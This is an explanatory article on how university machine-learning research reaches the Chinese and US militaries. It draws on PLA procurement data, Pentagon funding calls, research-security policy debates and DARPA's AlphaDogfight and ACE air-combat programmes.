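# How university machine learning research reaches the military in China, the United States and elsewhere, and what it costs to control it

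## What does it mean for university research to reach a military?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. Companies now build the largest systems, but university groups still publish many of the methods, release software and train people whom other employers hire. Armed forces are interested because some of the patterns have military uses. In March 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, asked scientists for a "smart camera" that could be carried on an unmanned vehicle and report events such as a car approaching a checkpoint. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found that request among some 7,000 of the department's funding documents from 2007 to 2023.

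Research with both civilian and military applications is called dual-use. A camera that detects abandoned objects, for example, could be useful in an airport or on an infantry patrol. Nearly all machine learning research is dual-use, so the label does little to distinguish one project from another. People also draw the line between weapons research and other work in odd places. In a debate at Carnegie Mellon University over the ethics of military funding, computer scientists counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as "non-weapons" work because the university had not itself mounted a weapon on it.

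### What leaves the laboratory

A typical project produces a paper and some code, often a dataset and a trained model, and a few people who know how to repeat the work. These can reach a military in quite different ways.

A paper describes a method and reports how well it worked. Anyone can read it, but the reader still has to turn the description into working software, and authors tend to leave out the settings that failed and the tricks that made training run. Released code provides most of what is missing. Copying it is free, and the author rarely learns who has done so.

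A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the computer adjusts during training. Training a large model can cost more than most laboratories can afford. Running it costs far less, and so does fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on one's own examples. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore avoids the cost of the original training. A model's answers can also help train other models. The Jerusalem Post cites a June 2026 Reuters review of how Chinese military researchers used the outputs of American AI models to train domestic systems. Those models came from companies, but a university model that the public can query would serve the same purpose.

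Datasets are as easy to copy as code but often less useful to a military. Photographs taken from cars on Californian roads are little help in training a program that must find vehicles from a drone, through smoke, so an army may have to collect and label its own images.

People spread research more slowly than downloads do, and each person can work in only a few places at once, but they carry knowledge that nobody wrote down. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that technology transfer can be intangible and happen through access, training or collaboration. Unlike downloads, people also leave a trail of visas, CVs and payrolls, which is probably one reason so many of the rules concern people and partnerships.

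### Five routes

University work gets from the laboratory to an armed force by five main routes.

- Paid work for a military. The armed force, or a body that buys for it, gives the university a grant or contract. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, read 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) published in 2023 and 2024, and found among the top winners the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven Chinese public universities with deep ties to the PLA and the defence industry.
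- Open publication. The military reads what everyone can read. In 2024 a Pentagon programme for university research devoted a whole topic to generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic artificial images and other data that a group at the University of Montreal had published ten years earlier.
- People who move. Students and staff take jobs in or around the armed forces, sometimes by design: the Pentagon's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which pays professors to do ambitious basic research, also aims to train students "for the defense workforce".
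- Joint research. Scientists at two institutions share a project, and one of the institutions has military ties. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), an investigation by a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, describes Americans working on hypersonics, or flight at more than five times the speed of sound, with one of the Seven Sons.
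- Spin-out companies. Someone founds a firm on university research and the firm sells to the military. The same committee alleges that a Chinese doctoral student moved research from an Air Force-funded laboratory at Duke University to China, where, in NBC News's account, the student built a billion-dollar business on it.

The Duke case concerns materials that bend microwaves around an object, not machine learning, but it shows how several routes can combine. The work began with Pentagon funding. The student then encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, which the Duke faculty approved, and the two sides published together. Later the student moved home and started a company. A search only for contracts, or only for joint papers, would have found only part of this.

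### Contact, uptake, fielding

Claims about military use can be sorted into three grades by what they establish. Contact means that a university and a military-linked body worked together. Uptake means that a military-linked body adapted, cited or bought the work. Fielding means that armed forces use a system built on the work.

Suppose a doctoral student in Ohio and a lecturer at a Chinese university with defence ties publish a method for spotting small boats in cloudy satellite pictures. The paper lists both names and both employers, which is good evidence of contact but poor evidence of anything else, including who did what. The two may have shared a laboratory for a year, or the lecturer may have sent a set of labelled pictures and never met the student. AAU and APLU (2025), two associations of American universities, reminded Congress that scientists may credit a colleague as co-author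 for the use of a dataset or a model.

Two years later, engineers at a Chinese naval institute download the code, retrain the program on radar images and report how well it finds patrol craft. This is uptake, and it would be even without the lecturer, because the engineers needed only the public code. Showing fielding would take evidence that ships or aircraft in service run software that uses the method, such as a technical manual, recovered equipment or a purchase record detailed enough to name the method. By the time anyone finds such evidence, the navy may have replaced the student's method with a better one. Even proof of fielding would not show whether the paper made any difference if the navy could have got the same result from a dozen other public methods.

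The best-known figures in this debate count collaborations. The House Select Committee on the CCP found about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese collaborators. It tied just over 700 of them to China's defence research and industrial base. The total covers every field, from quantum sensing to advanced materials, and includes papers based on who wrote and funded them, regardless of what the PLA later did with the research. In the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026), John Moolenaar credited the same investigation with finding approximately 2,400 publications and did not explain the difference.

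In its case studies, the committee claims more than contact, so the exact wording matters. In its 2025 account of the Duke affair, the committee wrote that Chinese state media had reported mass production of stealth materials "likely to be used" on the J-20 fighter. By July 2026, Moolenaar told a hearing that the research "reportedly contributed" to stealth capabilities associated with that aircraft. The claim had changed from a likely future use to a reported contribution, which is most of the difference between uptake and fielding.

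### From basic research to a fielded system

Governments classify research by how close it is to practical use. Basic research seeks new knowledge of how things work, without a specific application in view. Applied research seeks knowledge for a particular practical aim. Development uses existing knowledge to make something that works outside the laboratory. In an example from the US budget office, repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), studying how plant genomes change can be basic research, while optimising the genome of one crop species is applied research.

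The Pentagon divides the sequence into more stages, each with a numbered budget code. The names in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and the example follows the invented boat-spotting project until it enters service.

| Code | Pentagon's name for the stage | What it might mean for the boat-spotter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Why do image-recognition programs fail when part of the picture is missing? |
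| 6.2 | Applied research | A method that finds small boats through cloud |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | A trial of the method on real satellite pictures |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | A prototype that runs on a patrol aircraft's computer |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | The finished product, tested as the navy would use it |
| 6.7 | Operational systems development | Upgrades once crews are using it |

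Code 6.6 funds management and support. Code 6.8, which the Pentagon added in its 2021 budget request, funds software pilot programmes. Software does not always pass through the stages in order. A team can take a published model, fine-tune it and hand it to users in weeks.

Universities are concentrated at the top of the table, and received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Basic and applied research together took only about $10 billion of the Pentagon's $148 billion budget for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal year 2024, or 7 per cent, according to official US statistics in NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. But the Pentagon supplies 46 per cent of federal funding for university research in computer and information sciences,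 and 42 per cent of all research money at Carnegie Mellon.

Some Pentagon calls for proposals also blur the line between basic and applied research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires it to bear on long-term national security needs. Another call, for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", funds its core as basic research and offers a path to applied funding to researchers who want to continue. Widder and colleagues conclude that the basic label lets scientists avoid thinking about what their work is for. They read calls for proposals, though, and not the resulting contracts, so their evidence shows what the Pentagon hoped to fund but not how close any one project came to military use.

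It is hard to trace university research to a military from public sources, because the university usually drops out of the record around the middle of the table. This is largely because scientists normally publish basic and applied research, while firms and governments normally restrict the results of design and production. DARPA's *Fundamental Research* policy, quoting a 1985 presidential directive, uses this contrast to define fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication, which US rules largely leave uncontrolled. Funding also shifts from professors to defence contractors at about the same point. The contractors' engineers rewrite the code, merge it with other code and rename it, and they have no reason to cite anybody. A university that stays involved may keep its restricted work separate. Carnegie Mellon's policy is that military-funded work in its academic departments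 should by default be free to publish, and it sends most restricted projects to "semi-autonomous" units.

So the public record contains plenty of evidence of contact between universities and militaries but very little evidence of fielding, and it would look that way whether or not much university research ended up in weapons. A lack of public information about a project's later stages doesn't prove that it ended in the laboratory or that it led to a secret weapon.

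### Two views of openness

Research security refers to rules and checks meant to stop foreign governments from misusing publicly funded research. Congress has never defined the term in law. The working definition comes from White House guidance and covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

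The dispute over whether to restrict university research goes back at least to 1982, when the US National Academies weighed complaints that American science was strengthening Soviet forces against scientists' fears that controls would slow their work. A 1985 US directive favoured openness. It said the government should classify any federally funded research it needed to restrict and leave the rest unrestricted. In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists that has long advised the US government on defence, judged those principles still valid. It also listed what had changed since 1985, including the growing importance of civilian technology to military performance, competition from China, and concern about military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology.

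One camp thinks these changes have made the directive out of date. The majority on the House Select Committee on the CCP says American taxpayers are helping to arm a rival. They argue that scientific openness depends on reciprocity, which Chinese institutions do not offer. In their view, those institutions work under state direction towards military goals, and China has restricted foreign access to its own largest database of academic papers. The committee's *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) argues that the label "fundamental" makes research "more easily exploitable", because it keeps the work in the open where China's weapons programmes can draw on it. As a remedy, Moolenaar proposed in 2025 to deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with organisations that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk.

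The other camp credits open science for the lead that the rules are meant to protect. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, attributed American leadership to open research, the best universities and foreign talent (*Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna’s Opening Statement*, 2026). AAU and APLU add that joint projects show Americans where Chinese laboratories have pulled ahead. Pentagon guidance from August 2025 supports their case, holding that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit" from controlling it. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, makes a similar case in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025). The report argues that the idea of an American edge to protect is gravely outdated, and finds that co-authorship between the two countries has already fallen by about 20 per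 cent.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Khanna told the same hearing that the PLA must not turn American research into weapons, "Not quantum. Not sensitive AI", and complained that the administration was cutting the offices that work to prevent this. The university associations accept that some collaborations should be off limits. Widder and colleagues are concerned instead with university research reaching the Pentagon.

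The camps disagree partly about the facts of what a collaborator gains that a reader does not. According to the Congressional Research Service, American research-security policy mostly targets relationships rather than information. If the Ohio student had worked without the Chinese lecturer, the paper on boats would still have appeared, and the naval institute could still have downloaded the code. But the lecturer would have missed the failed experiments, advice given in person, and perhaps the use of better computers. Those might be worth a great deal to a navy or almost nothing, depending on how good its own engineers already are. The student would have missed the same things from the lecturer, and that could be the larger loss in a field where the Chinese laboratory is ahead.

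## How does the Chinese military get machine learning from universities?

The PLA can buy research from Chinese universities without an American co-author. Its units pay for algorithms, prototypes and simulation software, and they advertise some of this work on public websites, so outsiders know more about these contracts than about most other dealings between Chinese universities and the armed forces. A contract counts as uptake, but the public notices rarely show what the buyer did with the work.

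### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have been trying to join the civilian and defence economies since the end of the Mao era. Deng Xiaoping began in 1978 by encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the wider economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) says that military-civil fusion is meant to let the PLA draw on the technology and resources of the whole economy, and to let outsiders bid for military work. The bidding is supposed to bring competition into a defence sector that a few inefficient state conglomerates have long dominated. China's 2017 national plan for AI applies the idea to research by calling for coordination among universities, research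 institutes, companies and the military industry.

Officials now use the phrase less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and think the goals have stayed the same. Officials may be avoiding the phrase because the US government has cited it to justify restrictions on Chinese students and companies, but that is a guess. A search of Chinese documents for the phrase will miss much of what the PLA is buying.

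Under military-civil fusion, PLA units often write down what they want, ask for bids and pay the winner, although the Communist Party may well have the power to take what it wants from any laboratory in the country.

### From notice to award

In January 2015 the PLA opened a weapons procurement website, weain.mil.cn, partly to help private companies enter the defence market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. That April it ran its first open, competitive tender through the site. Five bidders, some military and some civilian, won work worth about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million), according to People's Daily Online's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less* (2015). In 2017 the PLA's procurement department posted more than 2,000 research projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan, according to Proto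 Thema's *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies* (2017).

A purchase typically begins when a PLA unit publishes a notice saying that it plans to buy something, requesting price quotations, or opening a full tender. The unit describes the product and sets a deadline and conditions for bidders. A common condition is at least three years in operation.

Bidders then write a proposal that meets the listed requirements and submit it for evaluation. The PLA hires outside agencies to handle some of its tenders, which creates a security risk. South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets* describes an agency that kept many confidential documents on unprotected computers. The PLA revoked its qualifications and barred military units from signing new contracts with it.

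After choosing a supplier, the buyer publishes the winner's name, up to three of the bidders and, in about three-quarters of cases, the price. Sometimes it skips the competition and publishes a sole-source notice naming a single supplier. The two sides then sign and carry out the contract, but the public record usually ends with the award. Xi approved new rules for supervising the contract stage in March 2022 (Grevatt 2022).

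Thousands of organisations bid, even though most contracts are small. A supplier that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only and sole-source work, which outsiders never see and can pay better than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also get government subsidies.

### What the PLA buys from research institutions

To assemble their 2,857 award notices, McFaul and colleagues at CSET first searched for Chinese keywords that suggested a link to AI. They then used a longer list of keywords to classify these notices by their project titles, and separately used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to check each notice against a written definition. If the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided; otherwise the researchers accepted the result.

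The definition covers anything that may involve building or using AI, hardware that may contain AI, such as autonomous vehicles, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but it excludes medical systems. The title keywords included "software", "data" and "server". The total therefore includes drones and data systems as well as machine learning, and a narrower definition would give a much smaller number. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent". It found only 1,617 tenders.

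McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one of the 2,857 contracts. They looked closely only at the 338 that had won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, so the figures below leave out any university with a single contract. They sorted the repeat winners into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

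| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total stated value | Average contract, where stated | Contracts with no stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Research institutions won about 11 per cent of the $387.1 million in contracts with a stated price. The true share could be higher, because buyers withheld the price on more than a third of their contracts. If those contracts were worth the same on average as the rest, the research institutions' total would rise to about $68 million, still far less than the state-owned firms won. But nobody outside the PLA knows whether the withheld prices are typical, and buyers might have more reason to hide large ones.

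The state-owned firms' total also includes a lot of research, because the big defence conglomerates run their own institutes. These institutes won 121 of the contracts, worth $132.9 million, or three times as much as all the universities and academies together. A Nanjing institute belonging to the electronics conglomerate CETC won a single $5.1 million contract for a big-data information system. The average university or academy contract was worth $161,438, which is closer to the cost of a small laboratory project than to that of a weapon.

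The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes across the country, was the largest winner among the research institutions, with 92 contracts worth $19.8 million. Its Institute of Automation, for example, won one contract for algorithms that process audio and another for algorithms that detect magnetic anomalies, which patrol aircraft use to look for submarines.

The Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 contracts in total, with at least one going to each university. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology rather than the education ministry. They also train people for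 weapons work. Nanjing University of Science and Technology, for example, offers courses on target detection and intelligent rocket systems.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, won 33 contracts, the most of the seven. One, worth about $167,000, was for "The Development of a Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System". Another, for almost $700,000, was for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Chinese military notices often include the word "certain" in place of the equipment's name. Harbin Engineering University won ten contracts, including one for a "Mission Reconstruction Model for UUV Swarms". UUVs are unmanned underwater vehicles, so the buyer apparently wanted software that lets a group of them reorganise during a mission.

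All other research institutions won 224 contracts. (The three subtotals add up to 430, but the study gives a total of 423 for research institutions and does not explain the difference.) On either figure, these other institutions won more than half of the contracts, but they averaged only about five each, compared with 16 for the Seven Sons.

McFaul and colleagues think their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, because they include only public notices. The public notices also can't be treated as representative of the secret ones, since the PLA presumably chooses what to publish. For instance, Northwestern Polytechnical University's national research centre for drone systems does not appear in the data. Its work may be secret, or the notices may name only the university.

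### Civilian universities

It is no surprise that the Seven Sons sell to the PLA. The newer finding is that universities foreign partners have usually regarded as civilian also do. McFaul and colleagues call a university civilian if it answers to the education ministry, a provincial or local government, or another agency outside the security services. Most of the 55 research institutions in the table meet that definition.

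Two of them, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University, are among China's best known. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts, more than Harbin Engineering University, and Tsinghua won seven. One of Shanghai Jiao Tong's was titled "Research on Bidirectional Control Method for Neural Network Decision-Making Module". One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which could help to test how easily a drone's targeting system can be fooled. Neither university belongs to the military, but both had known ties to the defence industry. Shanghai Jiao Tong has agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding conglomerates, and its president publicly praised its military-civil fusion work in 2022. Tsinghua has agreements with two aerospace conglomerates.

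Universities with little or no reputation for military work appear further down the list. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published the China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019 to rate the risk of working with Chinese institutions. Of the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts, the tracker rates 29 as high or very high risk, including all of the Seven Sons. It rates 14 as medium or low risk and omits the other eight. A foreign university that relied on the tracker to vet its partners in 2024 would have had no high-risk warning about 22 universities that were selling to the PLA. The institute announced an update in August 2025.

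East China Normal University, which the tracker rates as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned vehicles, probably so they can tell a road from a wall and plan a route. Nankai University, also rated low risk, won three. Beijing Jiaotong University, rated medium risk, won seven, including one for a module that measures the uncertainty of a reinforcement-learning system, a program trained by rewarding good outcomes. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won three, including one for prototype hardware that helps a swarm navigate together.

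McFaul and colleagues conclude that these contracts "are not for basic research" and have "clear military applications". Their conclusion about the purpose is well supported, because a military buyer presumably wants the work for military ends. It is harder to tell how close the work is to use, since award notices contain little technical detail. They write that the projects "may" or are "likely" to serve particular ends, and they leave detailed analysis to later studies of the original requests. A module that measures uncertainty could go into a weapon or support further research at a military laboratory, and software that maps a vehicle's surroundings would also suit a delivery robot.

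The paper also calls the civilian universities "emerging" suppliers, but its two years of notices can't show that, because they include no earlier period for comparison. East China Normal University, for example, may have been selling to the PLA for twenty years. The word is fair for the companies, since two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, but the universities are much older. The data do show some growth in purchases overall, from 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the first four months of 2023 are missing).

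The study credits contracts to whole institutions, so a few small awards are poor evidence about any one laboratory, let alone a linguist or chemist on the same campus. This matters to foreign universities because many of these civilian universities have partners in the United States and Europe, and most of the research institutions in the study are not under US sanctions. A foreign partner usually has to judge one research group and what else it works on, rather than a whole university.

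### What the PLA asks for

Award notices show who sells to the PLA, but the requests it publishes beforehand show more about what it wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests and then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

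The requests cover sea, land, air, space and cyberspace, and many seem designed to offset American strengths. The PLA wants AI that can recognise submarines by sound, help torpedoes home in on a target and combine data from several kinds of sensor to track ships. It would have wanted the boat-spotting student's method. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Another was for a library of faces, voices and scenes that could produce deepfakes, meaning realistic fake video and audio, from source material in at least ten languages.

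Many of the requests have small budgets and ask for results within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues infer from this that the PLA is experimenting and expects some projects to fail. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The short deadlines probably help university groups that already have a working method and only need to adapt it, since three months leaves little time for new research. The requirement that bidders have operated for three years also excludes new companies but not established universities.

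Companies are a more obvious source of large language models than universities, because they make China's most capable ones. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units had asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that dozens of procurement documents specified DeepSeek's models within six months. The university contracts that the CSET researchers describe are mostly for narrower work, such as a control method, a simulator or a sensing algorithm.

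The requests are evidence to treat cautiously. The researchers did not count them by task, because many were too vague to classify or covered several tasks. They also did not cite individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive and partly because the PLA's notices are no longer online, so a reader who wants to check a quotation has to write to the researchers. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because a unit can publish more than one notice for the same purchase.

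### Obstacles between the contract and the field

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, and an award shows that somebody agreed to supply it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to working systems that the PLA adopted, or how well any of them performs. Several obstacles could stop a university's software from reaching soldiers.

The lack of data may be the hardest problem to fix. A university group can train navigation software on the roads around its campus, but it cannot easily get pictures of a beach under fire. The PLA has few to give it because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Simulation can fill part of the gap, which may be one reason simulators appear so often in the contracts.

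Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But commanders have to know when the software is wrong, and officers whom the PLA does not trust to make decisions may not be good at that either. Chinese scholars also often worry about keeping networks secure in wartime, and many of the requested systems would be useless without a network.

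Procurement is a third difficulty. The PLA has to publish its needs to attract new suppliers, and foreign analysts can learn from each notice what it lacks. If it publishes less, fewer outsiders will bid. State conglomerates are still protected from competition for major weapons, and McFaul and colleagues describe the results of a decade of reform as mixed. Research institutions won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, against 63 per cent for state firms, but the notices list only the three most competitive bids, which inflates every bidder's success rate.

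American policy seems to have restricted access to computing power less than intended, at least for some buyers. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a university with close ties to the PLA had bought advanced American chips only the month before.

McFaul and colleagues give no evidence that the PLA has fielded anything from the university contracts they describe. Their clearest case of a fielded system is a company's drone, the TB-001. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, sold it to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. A drone near another country's coast is easy to photograph and identify, but it could be running an algorithm from a university in Xi'an or Shanghai without anyone outside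 the PLA being able to tell.

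## How does Pentagon money turn university research into military systems?

The Pentagon advertises research grants on a public website, grants.gov, and the professors who win them usually publish what they find. Outsiders can therefore follow American research some way past the award, while the public record of Chinese research tends to stop there. Even for American research, public information becomes scarce well before the work reaches a weapon.

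### From a call to a grant

The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research pay universities for research relevant to their services. They award much of this money through calls for proposals issued every year or so. One of these, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), invites proposals on a new list of topics each year, mostly in science and engineering. DARPA is separate from the services. Its managers choose a problem, pay several teams to work on it for a few years, and leave the services to adopt whatever succeeds.

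Scientists often have to apply for Pentagon funding in two rounds. For a partnership with historically Black and minority-serving universities, the Army Research Laboratory first asks for a white paper, a short outline of the idea. It then invites only the best applicants to submit full proposals and sends them comments on their outlines, so Army scientists can influence a project before the university formally proposes it. In another call, the laboratory requires applicants to declare all their outside support and affiliations, which would include foreign ones, and carries out a security review before making an award.

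A basic-research grant, under budget code 6.1, normally ends with papers and graduates. Taking the work further requires money for applied research (6.2) and then for trials (6.3), often from another office and for another team. The Pentagon spends about three times as much on applied research as on basic research. Some offices invite proposals for both at once, as the Office of Naval Research did in a call on AI "for future naval applications".

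The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal year 2024, according to Widder and colleagues. That is a little over 1 per cent of its $148 billion for all such work that year, and it covers companies and government laboratories as well as universities. Two years later Congress authorised $855.7 billion for the Pentagon as a whole, according to *House Passes FY26 NDAA* (Agarwal, 2025), an article for an association of research universities. Companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne contrasts AI with older military technologies, which governments paid to develop for their own needs. The Pentagon can't expect its AI budget to steer the whole field, though it can use that money to steer a university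 laboratory that depends on it.

### What the calls ask for

Widder and colleagues studied federal funding calls to learn what the Pentagon wants from academic AI researchers. They started with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon, and then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents. They built a search engine for these, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 themes. They then closely read a selection that included calls from MURI, the Vannevar Bush fellowship and a social science programme called Minerva, as well as DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

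They describe the work as opening lines of investigation and did not try to measure how common any theme was. They chose which calls to discuss, so the quotations show what some Pentagon officials wrote but not what a typical call looks like.

They argue that even basic-research grants enlist academics in military aims. Part of the evidence is that officials mention battlefield uses in calls for basic research. In one, the Army Research Office suggested that work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help with "field artillery targeting". Applicants learn to describe their own research problems in similar terms.

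Widder and colleagues also identify a habit they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a method, point out that it fails under realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the failure. In a 2021 MURI call, for instance, officials credited reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go but questioned how well it would work on practical problems. The Pentagon then pays for the fix that makes the method useful to a military.

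One reply is that such grants pay for general knowledge. On its basic research website, the Pentagon quotes the engineer Vannevar Bush's view that basic research "creates the fund" from which practical applications come. Hospitals and air forces can both read a proof about when a learning program will fail, and it is equally useful to them.

Some of what Widder and colleagues found supports this reply. In their calls, officials tended to ask for methods shortly after those methods became popular among academics. Control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, network science took over around 2012, and AI spread into almost every topic after 2021. In 2017 and 2018, when deep learning was already transforming computer science, officials complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade applicants to use it. Here the Pentagon seems to follow academic fashion more than lead it.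 Widder and colleagues partly accept this, since they say enlistment runs in both directions, with researchers' promises also shaping the calls.

The disagreement is mostly about what professors would have done without the money. If a group would have written the same paper on a civilian grant, the Pentagon has paid for general knowledge and a little goodwill. If the group chose its problem to fit the call, the money has influenced what gets researched. Settling this would require comparing what laboratories published before and after they won Pentagon grants, ideally with similar laboratories that applied and lost, because calls for proposals don't show what a group would otherwise have studied. The moral question would remain even then, because a professor whose work didn't change would still know who was paying and roughly why. Gururaja, one of the paper's three authors, acknowledges that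 military funding partly supports his research, though not this study.

### From algorithm to aircraft

DARPA had begun testing reinforcement learning on a practical military problem before the 2021 call. In 2019 the agency started Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to automate dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft) and to learn when pilots will trust software to do the flying. As a preliminary, it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA wanted to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*) and to attract more AI developers to the main programme (DARPA, 2020).

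The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a defence laboratory that the university runs separately from its teaching departments, built the simulator. APL engineers started with an open-source package for training a program to fly one aircraft, and extended it to handle several F-16s. The package calculates the physics of flight with JSBSim, which is also open-source.

The academic algorithm enters through Lockheed Martin's team, whose method Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They trained their program with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published in 2018. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Soft actor-critic maximises the sum, over every moment t, of

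r(t) + αH(t)

where r is the reward, H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the program's choices are, and α sets how much unpredictability counts. The program therefore keeps trying different manoeuvres until it has a good reason to prefer one. This matters in a dogfight because there are many ways to turn and few of them end well.

The simulator rewarded a program only for damaging its opponent. To do damage, the program had to keep the opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its aircraft's nose, at a range where damage fell linearly from 1 per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An untrained program would almost never reach that position by luck, so it would learn nothing. Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge of dogfighting. They trained three programs with different rewards, each for a different part of the fight, and then a fourth to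 choose among them as the fight went on.

Lockheed Martin's program won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and came second in the tournament. Heron Systems, a small Maryland defence contractor, won, and its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Heron trained its program largely by having versions of it fight one another, The Decoder reported in *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. Heron drew inspiration from AlphaStar, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, so its program is a poor example of university research turning into a weapon.

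The human pilots were at some disadvantage. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and heading, without the errors of real sensors. Losing a simulated aircraft also has no real consequences. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes a tactic that would have broken training rules, which normally bar pilots from flying straight at each other or coming within 500 feet. The contest was part of a five-year, $2 billion DARPA effort to prepare AI for combat, according to the same article.

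In December 2022 ACE moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A. This is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, which engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four organisations whose software flew it: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL. The aircraft fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons and had a safety pilot on board. The programme's managers skipped a planned phase of testing on smaller aircraft, and they think this saved a year or more.

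Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes them as the first of their kind. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the fights. Neither account reports how many of the fights the AI won. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

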